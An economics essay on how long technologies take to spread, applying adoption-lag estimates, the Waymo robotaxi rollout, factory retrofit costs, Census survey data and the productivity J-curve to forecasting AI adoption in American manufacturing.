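More than two famous cases are needed to show how much lags vary. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Later studies of more technologies found similar averages, with 42 years for 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) and 41 years for 31 in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026).

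These figures measure the time between a technology's invention anywhere and its arrival in a particular country, not the time it needs to spread through an economy. The average includes many poor countries, which tend to get new technologies late, so 45 years is probably too long an estimate of arrival in the United States. A US forecast based on it would also leave out the years between arrival and widespread use. These two errors work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

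Economists rarely have a record of the day a technology arrived, so they infer the date from the shape of its later growth. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft explains the reasoning. When a country has only a few versions of a technology, each additional one raises productivity a lot, and later additions matter less. Growth is therefore rapid just after arrival and then slows. In simplified form, the equation is

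log of output from the technology = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T − D),

where t is the current year, T is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The term b × t is a steady trend, and a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology.

Suppose a country's electricity output grew 20 percentage points faster than its trend in 1920 and 10 points faster in 1925. The last term of the equation adds c/(t − T − D) to growth, so this contribution halves when the time since arrival doubles. That time doubled between 1920 and 1925, so electricity arrived in 1915. With an invention date of 1882, the adoption lag is 33 years. Halving the country's electricity use in every year would lower a but leave the estimated date unchanged.

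Real data are much noisier than this. Fink and colleagues could use only 57 per cent of their country-technology pairs. They discarded the rest as imprecise or implausible, for example when the equation put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. The next table gives some of their averages and the event each is measured from.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Average adoption lag, years |
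|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954, laboratory cell | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973, prototype | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch | 2 |

Lags have become shorter. Fink and colleagues find that in advanced economies the lag falls by about 0.7 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented. Their trend line gives a lag of 39 years for a technology invented in 1820 and 10 years for one invented in 2020. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption had been speeding up for two centuries, so the change began long before digital technology.

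The table probably exaggerates the speed-up. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a laboratory cell but 4G from the day customers could buy it, so the 4G figure excludes all development time. Their data also end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 is missing from the sample if its lag is longer than 14 years. The short lags are good evidence about digital services that run on existing networks but weaker evidence about equipment, since solar power took longer to arrive than the car did.

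Output also depends on how intensively a technology is used after it arrives. A factory with one electric motor has adopted electricity, but it produces little more than before. On average, developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-curve no longer describes diffusion once they measure intensity of use. An S-curve may fit the share of factories that own a robot but not the amount of work the robots do.

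### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest precedent so far for AI that has to work in the physical world. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. The following year, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won.

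Many people took this progress to mean that driverless cars would soon be common. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021, and Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, cited in The Gradient, reviewed 31 predictions that industry insiders had made since 1960, and all 27 that had come due were wrong. Eight of the 31 were Musk's, so the predictions were not all independent, and companies looking for investors have reasons to sound optimistic.

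Waymo, which began as a project at Google in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, fifteen years after the successful desert race. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the company reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it began opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, instead counts 13 metropolitan areas.

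Counting cities makes the service look larger than it is. Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but the German version of Herger's post reproduces Bloomberg's estimates: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only a little over 50 each in Houston and Orlando. Across the ten cities with numerical estimates, the total is about 3,600 cars. California's regulator also publishes ride counts. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

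Dividing those rides by the California fleet gives about 24 rides per car per day. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo would provide roughly 2.6 million rides a month across the country. The four million monthly rides in Herger's headline would require about 37 rides per car per day, which seems high.

Americans have around 280 million registered vehicles, so about one in 80,000 is a Waymo. A robotaxi is much busier than a private car. If a private car makes three trips a day, one robotaxi makes as many trips as eight private cars, and Waymo's share of trips is about one in 10,000. Reaching half of all trips would take a little over twelve doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen around 2039, but early growth can be a very poor guide, as the electricity figures show. Hubbard also finds that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles, so replacing half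 of all car trips with robotaxis would take more driving than those trips do now.

The delay had two parts. During the fifteen years before the public service, engineers had to make the cars reliable in rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Since then, Waymo has had to add vehicles, depots and permits city by city. Better driving software can reach the whole fleet overnight, but providing another thousand rides a day takes about forty more cars. Tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service opened there, which suggests that demand for rides exceeded supply.

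A forecaster could have done better with the measured lags than with the insiders' predictions. If the 2005 desert race counts as the invention of the driverless car, the trend that Fink and colleagues found in advanced economies gives an adoption lag of 11 years, which puts the start of driverless service in 2016. It started in 2020, four years late. The estimate is much worse if the invention is dated to the late 1980s, when a German university team built a van that could steer itself along an empty motorway. Counting from 1987, the trend predicts a lag of 13 years, but the actual lag was 33.

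### Choosing the start date and the cases

The same history can support a short lag or a long one.

| Outcome | Start of the clock | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Factory productivity surge, from 1919 | First factory motor, 1883 | 36 |
| | Cheaper power from utilities, about 1914 | 5 |
| Faster growth with computers, from 1995 | Commercial computer, 1951 | 44 |
| | IBM personal computer, 1981 | 14 |
| Widespread driverless travel, not reached by 2026 | Desert race, 2005 | More than 21 |
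| | Public service, 2020 | More than 6 |

A lag counted from the earlier dates includes the time engineers spent making the technology good and cheap enough to use, while one counted from the later dates mostly measures how fast people bought it and reorganised around it. Either can work if the forecaster counts AI's lag from the same kind of event. Adding electricity's 36 years to the date of the newest AI model would count development time twice, because AI has already been through much of its own development.

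Jones compares the internet's effect between 1990 and 2020 with AI's between 2015 and 2045, so by his dates more than a third of the period has already passed. Counting the same thirty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2052. For physical work, the comparable product release may still be in the future. If nobody can yet buy a robot that reliably does most of a plant's manual work, the forecast also needs an estimate of when such a robot will go on sale.

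The averages also leave out technologies that failed. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor economies had widely adopted. Suppose that four of five inventions spread after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years and the fifth never does. The average for the successful four is 25 years. By then half of the successes have spread, but only two of all five inventions. Nuclear power spread, but its share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s, and supersonic airliners disappeared. A forecaster should therefore treat the measured lags as estimates for technologies that succeed, and estimate the chance of failure separately. The chance of failure matters less for AI on screens, which people already use widely, than for a new type of robot.

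The choice of examples can also bias a forecast towards long lags. Electricity is often cited in arguments about AI partly because its delay is famous. Covid-19 vaccines reached more than half of the world's people within about two years of the virus's discovery, which shows that a physical product can spread very quickly when the need is urgent and much of the equipment already exists. They are a poor model for rebuilding factories, though, because governments paid for them in advance and manufacturers already knew how to make them.

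### Whether AI could spread faster

How much of electricity's delay applies to AI depends on what caused it. Factories had to wait for utilities to build power stations and lines, but most plants already have the internet connection they need to use AI. Manufacturers also had to buy each motor, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing. These differences are good reasons to expect a shorter lag where only software is missing, but not where someone still has to make physical goods such as robots and moulds.

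AI could also help firms work out how to reorganise. Engineers argued from the 1890s until at least 1926 about whether to give every machine its own motor. An AI system that could simulate thousands of factory layouts might settle such a question within days, but this may not have saved much time. Crocker described the gains from individual motors in 1901, almost twenty years before the surge. In the meantime, the main obstacles were old buildings, unsuitable machines and expensive power, which a better layout design would not have removed.

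It makes sense for the owner of a plant that is already paid for to keep it until building and running a new one would cost less than running the old one. AI could shorten the wait by making new plants cheaper to build or far more productive. If it made them only slightly better, many old plants would stay open until they wore out.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions limit how fast AI can spread. Organisations have to change jobs, rules and responsibilities, and people can do this only at a limited pace, however quickly the technology improves. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also have to gain experience gradually, because they can't speed up learning by allowing many real accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor add that rapid growth in the number of users is weak evidence of diffusion, since someone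 who uses a chatbot once a week has hardly changed how they work.

Driverless cars illustrate the safety part of this argument. Waymo needed years of supervised driving before it could remove the driver, and a better algorithm could not have replaced all that experience. The London Underground illustrates the organisational part. Its train drivers still earn close to twice the national median even though, according to The Gradient, the technology to at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Better AI would not change this, because the obstacle is an agreement between people.

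An obvious objection is that measured lags have shortened. If institutions limit how fast technology spreads, that limit has risen a great deal since the nineteenth century. Fink and colleagues even report that developing economies use 4G 35 per cent more intensively than advanced ones. But their data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, so this result is not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's point about intensity.

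*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. It cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology eventually levels off but expects its successors to advance ever faster. The measured lags partly support this view, because they are shorter for later technologies. In advanced economies, though, the year of invention explains only about a fifth of the variation in lags, so a recent technology could still have a long one.

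A stronger reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that old organisations may not need to change. New firms can design their work around AI from the start and take customers from older ones, as Waymo did without waiting for taxi companies to reorganise. How fast AI spreads would then depend on how quickly new firms can grow, which can be very fast in software. This is harder in manufacturing, where a new firm needs a plant. New factories likewise adopted individual electric motors more readily than old ones did. Even after the investment boom of the 1920s, more than a fifth of American factory power came from steam, water and other engines that drove the machinery directly.

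## Connecting AI to an existing factory

Most of the factories that will be making goods in five years are already standing, so for now AI has to fit around machines and control systems that engineers chose long before it was available. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied a large sample of American plants with an average age of 29 years. In a plant that old, much of the cost of AI comes from work on the machines, the building and the routines around the software.

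### Finding a use that pays

Many plants stop at the first step because they know of no use for AI that would pay for itself. In 2021 the Census Bureau asked plant managers what was preventing or delaying their use of AI. McElheran and colleagues report that about 43 per cent named cost and 28 per cent difficulty finding a use. Lack of expertise came next at 12 per cent, then staff attitudes at 9 per cent, and only about 1 per cent named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. The top two answers overlap, since a use that saves too little will look too expensive.

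A manager can often work out the most an AI system could save before buying it. Suppose a pump at the casting plant fails once every three years and each failure costs $30,000 in lost production. Software that predicted the failures perfectly would save $10,000 a year, which may not cover the software's upkeep. Using AI to inspect castings is more promising because the work repeats all day. The cost of training a machine-vision system is largely fixed, which McElheran and colleagues give as one reason large plants use AI more than small ones.

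Some managers probably overlook profitable uses of AI because they know too little about it to judge whether it applies to their business. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* covers businesses in all industries. Those that did not plan to use AI most often said that it was not applicable to them, and the second most common reason was not knowing what AI could do.

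### Linking the model to the machines

The model then needs data from the line. In 2021, 91 per cent of American plants kept at least some of their operating information in digital form, but a casting machine from the 1990s may show its temperature only on a panel. An electrician can add a sensor fairly cheaply, but matching the readings to the parts is harder. If castings from four machines cool in the same basket and one cracks, nobody can tell which temperature reading belongs to it, so a model can't learn how temperature relates to cracking. The plant has to stamp a number on each casting or change how it moves them.

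McElheran and colleagues found that AI use was correlated with spending on cloud computing but not with spending on computers at the plant itself. After controlling for other differences between plants, they also found less AI use in plants that relied heavily on summary statistics and dashboards. Years of investment in older information systems therefore don't reliably indicate that a plant is ready for AI.

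Next, engineers have to connect the software to the programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run the machines. Each controller reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its valves and motors, then repeats this cycle every few milliseconds. A one-second pause that would go unnoticed in office software could ruin a part if it happened while metal was flowing into the mould. So the AI usually sends the controller a target, such as a cooling temperature, and the controller handles the timing. The engineers also program the controller to reject any target outside a safe range. Security takes more work, because many older controllers carry out any command that reaches them over the network, and an intruder could use the new link to send one.

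### Why AI usually advises before it controls

An AI error is harder to undo in a foundry than in a chatbot's reply, which the reader can delete. A bad temperature setting keeps producing bad castings until somebody notices. If the line makes 125 castings an hour and inspectors test samples every four hours, one wrong setting could spoil 500 castings, a loss of $6,000 at $12 each. The loss would be far larger if the setting cracked a mould or if weak parts ended up in cars.

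Plants therefore tend to let AI recommend settings while an operator decides whether to apply them. If the recommendations prove good, the plant may let the software change settings by itself within narrow limits, and widen those limits later. The plant still pays the operator under this cautious arrangement. The operator's review also protects the plant less than one might hope, because after a month of good recommendations, an operator may approve the next one without checking it.

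Letting the software experiment is also expensive. McElheran and colleagues describe an AI system that tries new settings on a production line already running reasonably well. Each trial can temporarily lower output, even if the system eventually finds better settings. The researchers also suggest that firms unsure of a new system may keep a backup line running.

A camera is easier to test, since it can run on the line and log its results while inspectors continue to make the decisions. Production doesn't stop, but the test can take a long time if the defect is rare. Suppose the carmaker wants evidence that the camera misses fewer than one in a hundred cracked castings. A camera that misses exactly 1 per cent has a probability of 0.99^n of catching n in a row, which falls below 5 per cent when n reaches 299. The plant therefore needs the camera to catch about 300 cracked castings without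 a miss to be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 1 per cent.

On a line that makes 2,000 castings a day, a test that needs 300 cracked castings takes three working weeks if one casting in a hundred is cracked, but six years if only one in 10,000 is. Engineers can shorten the test by borrowing cracked castings from other plants or by cracking some on purpose, although deliberate cracks may not look like natural ones. A faster AI model would not help, because the delay comes from waiting for cracked castings.

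### Safety rules for robots

A robot arm that lifts castings could hurt someone, which a camera that sorts them is unlikely to do. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first full revision since 2011 of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the guards and the parts that the robot carries. The revision made the requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops more explicit, added cybersecurity, and incorporated earlier guidance on people and robots that share a workspace. It also applies the word "collaborative" to an installation instead of a robot, because the same arm might be safe to stand beside when it carries a sponge but dangerous when it carries a blade.

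So even if an arm meets Part 1, somebody has to assess the risks of each installation, and do so again after a significant change. A new version of an AI model can change how the arm moves, so updating it may require another assessment. The usual solution is to keep the AI out of the safety functions. A separate safety controller limits the arm's speed and stops it when a person comes too close, regardless of the model's output. Engineers can then update the model without repeating the whole assessment, as long as those limits still protect people. But a low speed limit makes the robot less productive.

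Walking robots don't fit this approach well. Cutting the power usually makes an arm bolted to the floor safe, but it makes a walking robot fall over, perhaps onto someone. In 2025 ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. International standards typically take about three years to write. Plants can use walking robots in the meantime, but some early users have kept them in areas that people can't enter while the robots work. That removes much of the advantage of a machine built to move around spaces designed for people.

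The share of managers who named regulation or standards in 2021, 1 per cent, is a poor guide to how much safety rules will delay such robots. Most of the plants surveyed did not use AI, and the question covered every kind of AI, including sales forecasting.

VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, puts the price of an industrial robot at $20,000 to $150,000 and that of a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000. Prices are high partly because robot makers use so many different components that suppliers can't produce any of them in large numbers. The plant also has to pay for safety guards, engineering and the risk assessment.

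### Training people and keeping the system working

Every shift has to learn what the system does and how to run the line without it. Workers may also know things that are missing from the software's data. McElheran and colleagues cite research on an American car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve the process for everyone who did the same job. Such notes don't become data for a model unless somebody types them up, so a plant that drops the whiteboards when it installs AI may lose useful information without noticing.

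The NC Department of Commerce reports that most businesses using AI had made no changes to their operations to support it. Those that had made changes mostly developed new workflows and trained their staff. These figures understate how much a factory would have to do, because they cover all industries, including shops that use a chatbot to write advertisements and have little to reorganise.

The system also needs upkeep after everyone has learned to use it. Oil mist settles on the lens, lamps dim, and a new mould leaves a harmless mark that was not in the model's training data. The system will keep passing and rejecting parts as its accuracy falls, so the plant has to keep checking a sample by hand. A casting machine can run for thirty years, much longer than a software supplier is likely to support one version of its product.

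### The payback on one inspection line

Suppose the casting plant's managers want a camera to check every part on one line and send the doubtful ones to an inspector. The line makes 500,000 castings a year. These figures are hypothetical, but they show what determines whether the project pays for itself.

| One-off cost | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Cameras, lights and computer | 50,000 |
| Gate that diverts doubtful castings | 30,000 |
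| Programming the link to the line's controller | 34,000 |
| Collecting images and training the model | 40,000 |
| Trial alongside the inspectors | 30,000 |
| 16 hours of downtime at $1,000 an hour | 16,000 |
| Total | 200,000 |

Inspectors now spend 18 seconds on each casting, or 2,500 hours a year. The camera saves that time, which is worth $100,000 at $40 an hour. One casting in a hundred, or 5,000 a year, is defective. The inspectors miss 10 per cent of these and the camera misses 4 per cent, so 300 fewer bad parts reach the carmaker. If each costs $150 to trace and replace, the plant saves another $45,000.

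The camera also raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the good castings. It flags 9,750 castings a year, and slightly more than half of them are good. If the gate sent every flagged casting to scrap, the plant would lose about $59,000 worth of good castings a year. Paying an inspector to check each one for a minute costs only $6,500 a year. Even a fairly accurate system can therefore be worth much more when a person reviews what it flags than when it controls the gate's scrap decisions directly.

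The total saving is $138,500 a year, or 27.7 cents per casting. Upkeep costs $40,000 a year. The payback time is

one-off cost ÷ (saving per casting × castings per year − upkeep),

which comes to 200,000 ÷ 98,500, or about two years. The next table shows what happens at other levels of output if the one-off cost and the upkeep stay the same.

| Castings a year | Saving after upkeep, dollars a year | Payback, years |
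|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −12,300 | Never |
| 250,000 | 29,250 | 6.8 |
| 500,000 | 98,500 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 237,000 | 0.8 |

Halving the output more than triples the payback time, because upkeep takes a larger share of the savings. Below about 144,000 castings a year, the savings don't cover the upkeep. A small plant would need a simpler system or one it could share among several products. A plant with a second identical line could reuse the model and the controller code, so the second installation would cost about $126,000 and pay for itself in 1.3 years.

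The result also depends on how the plant uses the inspectors' freed time. If it keeps paying them but has no other work for them, the saving drops to $38,500 a year, which is less than the upkeep.

### A new plant designed around automation

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi avoided many of these problems by starting with an empty building. In July 2024 it presented a phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, that it had designed around automation. Xiaomi put the investment at 2.4 billion yuan, about $330 million, and the capacity at ten million phones a year. It said it had designed nearly all the production equipment itself and that the main processes could run around the clock without production workers. When one company specifies all the machines, it can make them share data from the start. A new factory also has no existing production to interrupt.

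The investment comes to $33 for each phone the factory can make in a year. If the factory ran at full capacity for ten years, the investment would add about $3.30 to the cost of each phone, ignoring interest. At a tenth of that output, it would add $33. Like the inspection camera, a new automated plant therefore needs large output to keep the cost per unit low, but it puts far more money at risk.

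These figures come from the company. Phones are also easy to automate because they are small, rigid and nearly identical. VerWey notes that industrial robots handle boxes and car parts well but fail badly with soft and stretchy materials. Xiaomi still needed trials despite having a new building, and had developed its methods in a smaller plant that could make one million phones a year. Tesla filled a new assembly line for its Model 3 with robots and conveyors, but removed some of them in 2018 because they were slowing production. Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake.

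Some differences between old and new plants are hard to remove later. McElheran and colleagues distinguish plants that make goods to order from those that make goods for stock, a choice that is more or less permanent once a plant is running. Plants that make goods for stock already plan around forecasts, so AI predictions should be easier to use there. Plants that make goods to order rely more on workers who respond to problems as they arise. The researchers also found that older plants lost more productivity than younger ones after adopting AI.

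Like factory owners in the age of steam, a firm whose old plant still works may not profit from replacing it. The casting plant would risk far less by spending $200,000 on a camera than by replacing the plant, even if the camera provided only a small part of the benefit. New plants make the most sense when a firm needs more capacity anyway, so an industry with growing sales will probably adopt AI faster than one with flat sales.

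### How many manufacturers use AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8 per cent of American plants used any AI in 2021. The figure comes from a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 establishments. The questionnaire covered both uses, such as quality control, and technologies, such as machine vision, to help managers remember AI inside equipment they had bought. The total includes plants that used AI only a little. When McElheran and colleagues adjusted for how heavily each plant relied on AI, the figure fell to around 8 per cent.

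More recent official figures come from a different Census Bureau survey, which is voluntary and goes to firms every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of about 10 per cent for a special round on AI that ended in February 2026. The 2021 survey's response rate was 68 per cent. The newer survey is better for tracking change from month to month than for judging whether use has risen since 2021.

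The wording of the question also matters a lot in manufacturing. Until autumn 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the new question raised the reported rate in manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 per cent, which implies a rise from 4.7 to 12.2 per cent. In professional services, such as law and engineering, the rate rose by only 47 per cent. About six in ten of the manufacturers now counted as AI users would not have been counted under the old question, presumably because they use AI in the office and not on the production line. Bonney and colleagues likewise found that businesses were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing.

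By February 2026, 13.9 per cent of manufacturers used AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate at 39.7 per cent for the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 19.8 per cent for all businesses in early May. Manufacturers were therefore about a third as likely to use AI as information businesses. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey, shows the national rate at 25.0 per cent by 1 November 2026. If manufacturing has kept pace since February, about a fifth of manufacturers now use AI for something.

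That last comparison is rough because the bureau reworded its question again in October. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) connects the change to an executive order about the term "Super Intelligence". The rate for a single industry is also noisy, with a standard error of 1 to 3 percentage points according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

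Workers use AI more than these figures suggest. Allen also reports a household survey from November 2025, and his figures imply that about 40 per cent of people in manufacturing used generative AI at work. The rate for firms can be much lower because one large manufacturer employs as many people as hundreds of small ones. Across all industries, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

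Industry and consultancy surveys give much higher figures, but they are weak evidence about the typical factory. The Manufacturers Alliance Foundation found that 93 per cent of just over 200 manufacturers had added AI initiatives within a year, but all of them were mid-size or large, and an initiative may be only a trial. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of all respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

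Goldschlag points out that a factory installed the first industrial robot in 1961, and that sixty years later 12 per cent of American manufacturing establishments used robots. AI has spread through manufacturing much faster, though mostly for work that needs no robot.

### How much AI agents can shorten the job

Much of the work so far has been programming, and AI agents can now do a great deal of it. An agent could read a plant's scrap and maintenance records and rank the most promising uses for AI within a day, which would help the managers who could not find a use for it. It could also work out what the labels in an old controller's program mean, write the link to the new software, test that link against a simulated production line, and draft the risk assessment. If agents wrote all the controller code and did half of the work on images in the hypothetical inspection project, the one-off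 cost would fall from $200,000 to $146,000, and the payback time at 500,000 castings a year would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 years.

At a smaller plant, cheaper upkeep would shorten the payback time more than cheaper installation would. At 250,000 castings a year, the same saving on installation would cut the payback time from 6.8 to 5.0 years. If agents instead halved the cost of upkeep by detecting when the model's accuracy was falling and retraining it, the payback time would be 4.1 years. With both savings it would be 3.0 years, and many firms that reject the project today might accept it. At 100,000 castings a year, the payback time would still be 19 years even with both savings.

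Agents save less time than money, because fitters still have to install the cameras and the gate while the line is stopped, as they do with new moulds. If the plant shuts down only in July and at Christmas, finishing the code in March instead of May doesn't change the installation date, but finishing it in June instead of August moves installation from Christmas to July, about five months earlier. The trial also still has to run until enough cracked castings have come through.

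Plant managers may also hesitate to give an agent access to a controller that moves hot metal. An engineer can first test the agent's code on a spare controller, which takes little time if the plant already has one. For a machine from the 1990s, the plant may have to find a second-hand spare.

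## Measuring the productivity loss that follows adoption

A plant that has just connected AI to its machines may produce less per worker than before. Measured productivity usually falls after adoption and later rises above its starting level, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Part of the fall can come from the way statisticians record investment, and part from real disruption on the factory floor. The cause affects how much of the loss the firm will recover, because training leaves it with valuable skills that the statistics omit, while a stopped production line may leave it with nothing.

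### How unrecorded investment distorts productivity

A firm that adopts AI has to train its staff, rewrite procedures and move people to new jobs. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) treats this work as investment that official figures miss. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson gives the example of a team that redesigns its company. The accounts record the redesign only as an expense, although they would have counted an office building put up by the same people as output.

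Suppose a factory's 100 employees make goods worth $20 million a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and instead work out new procedures for AI and train the others. The know-how they create is worth what it cost in lost output, $2 million a year, or $4 million in total. Afterwards it earns 10 per cent of that total, $400,000, each year.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
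| Goods produced, $ million a year | 20 | 18 | 20.4 |
| Unrecorded know-how produced, $ million a year | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Measured productivity (before = 100) | 100 | 90 | 102 |
| True productivity (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In years 1 and 2 the factory creates as much value as before, but its measured productivity is 10 per cent lower. From year 3 its measured productivity is 2 per cent too high, because the know-how is now an uncounted input. The rise from $18 million to $20.4 million would look like 13 per cent growth in a single year, although true productivity never changed. If AI also made the factory 5 per cent more productive from year 3, measured productivity would be 7 per cent above its starting level.

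For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in TFP growth. In simplified form, it is

understatement = h × i × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock),

where i is recorded investment in the new technology as a share of output, and h is the value of unrecorded investment that comes with each recorded dollar. If i is 1 per cent, h is 3, investment grows by 40 per cent a year and the stock by 20 per cent, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points. Suppose i later reaches 2 per cent, but investment growth slows to 5 per cent while the stock still grows by 10. The figures then overstate TFP growth by 0.3 points. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

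Nobody can observe h directly, so the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) infers it from share prices. If investors value a company's computers at far more than they cost, the excess should reflect know-how and the expense of installing them. It may also reflect market power or optimism, in which case the method overestimates hidden investment. The paper calculates that counting the hidden investment in computers and software would put American TFP 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017, compared with 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004. The gap was still widening decades after offices bought their first computers. On data up to 2017, the paper describes the effect of AI as small but growing.

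Syverson says that statistics can understate productivity for well over a decade, and that it is too early to tell where AI is on its curve. This makes the theory hard to disprove with national statistics, since slow measured growth could mean either that firms are investing heavily in know-how or that AI is not helping much. Evidence from individual firms and plants is more informative.

### The loss in American factories

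McElheran and colleagues looked for such losses in the Census Bureau's 2021 plant survey. To score each plant's AI use, they put its yes-or-no answers about uses and technologies on a common scale and added them up. They then rescaled the totals so that the average is zero and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely plants differ, is one. A plant that uses AI in many ways scores high, whether or not the AI works well.

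In the raw data, plants with one standard deviation more AI use have about 10 per cent more value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of materials and services. But plants that use AI are also larger, and the difference disappears among plants of similar size in the same industry. After McElheran and colleagues also allowed for differences in management, skills, age and machinery, one standard deviation more AI use went with 1.33 per cent lower TFP. The true loss could be larger, because well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI and the survey can't measure everything that makes a plant well run.

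To deal with this problem, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes AI use more likely but should not affect productivity in any other way. They chose an indicator for plants whose managers had not named lack of AI expertise as a barrier. These plants scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use than otherwise similar plants and produced about 6 per cent less value added with the same number of workers. The method attributes the whole 6 per cent to the small difference in AI use, then scales it up about twelvefold to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation increase. The resulting loss is 54 per cent for labour productivity and about 44 per cent for TFP.

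MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, which describes an earlier version of the research, gives the loss as around 60 percentage points. This is probably the same estimate, a coefficient of −0.587 in logarithms. That converts to a loss of 44 per cent, but is easy to misread as 59 per cent.

The 44 per cent estimate applies only to plants that would use AI heavily if they had the skills and would not otherwise. It does not cover plants keen enough on AI to have found the skills anyway. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the plants it does cover make up about 3 per cent of the sample. These plants were 42 per cent more likely than the average plant to belong to a company with several plants, but 60 per cent less likely to be highly digitised, so many of them may have installed AI before they had good data for it. When the researchers instead used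 a manager's statement that AI was widely used at the plant as the instrument, they found no significant effect on productivity.

Even for the 3 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent is hard to believe. The same method implies that a plant with one standard deviation more AI has 43 per cent fewer workers. Combined with the lower value added per worker, that would leave the plant with roughly a quarter of a comparable plant's value added, which few plants would survive. The 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide, from a loss of 13 per cent to one of 65 per cent.

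The instrument may be flawed. A manager who has never seriously considered AI has little reason to complain about a lack of AI skills, so plants whose managers do complain may be unusually ambitious and productive. If they were 2 per cent more productive for that reason alone, the twelvefold scaling would turn the difference into a false loss of more than 20 per cent.

McElheran and colleagues checked for such problems in job shops, which make small custom batches, and in firms with a single plant. In both groups, plants without a skills problem used no more AI than the others, so their productivity should not have differed either. The researchers found no significant difference, but the check is weak because the margins of error were wide enough to include the full 6 per cent gap found among all plants.

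McElheran and colleagues also compared firms with their own past, which does not require the instrument. They used a second sample of about 55,000 manufacturers, assumed that essentially none used AI in 2012, and measured what had changed by 2017. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent lower productivity. Errors in recording AI use would bias this estimate towards zero, but it is a much better guide to the typical manufacturer than the 44 per cent figure.

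### What goes wrong inside a plant

Unrecorded training could produce a loss of 1 or 2 per cent without any disruption. McElheran and colleagues argue that the losses are at least partly real, because each standard deviation increase in AI use also raised the stock of unfinished goods by $2.9 million. At the casting plant, for example, parts might pile up behind a new camera while inspectors recheck the ones it has flagged. The number of industrial robots also rose by about half, which suggests that plants had to change physical steps around the AI. These figures come from the same instrument, so their direction is more credible than their size. Component shortages in 2021 also left many manufacturers with half-finished products, whether or not they used AI.

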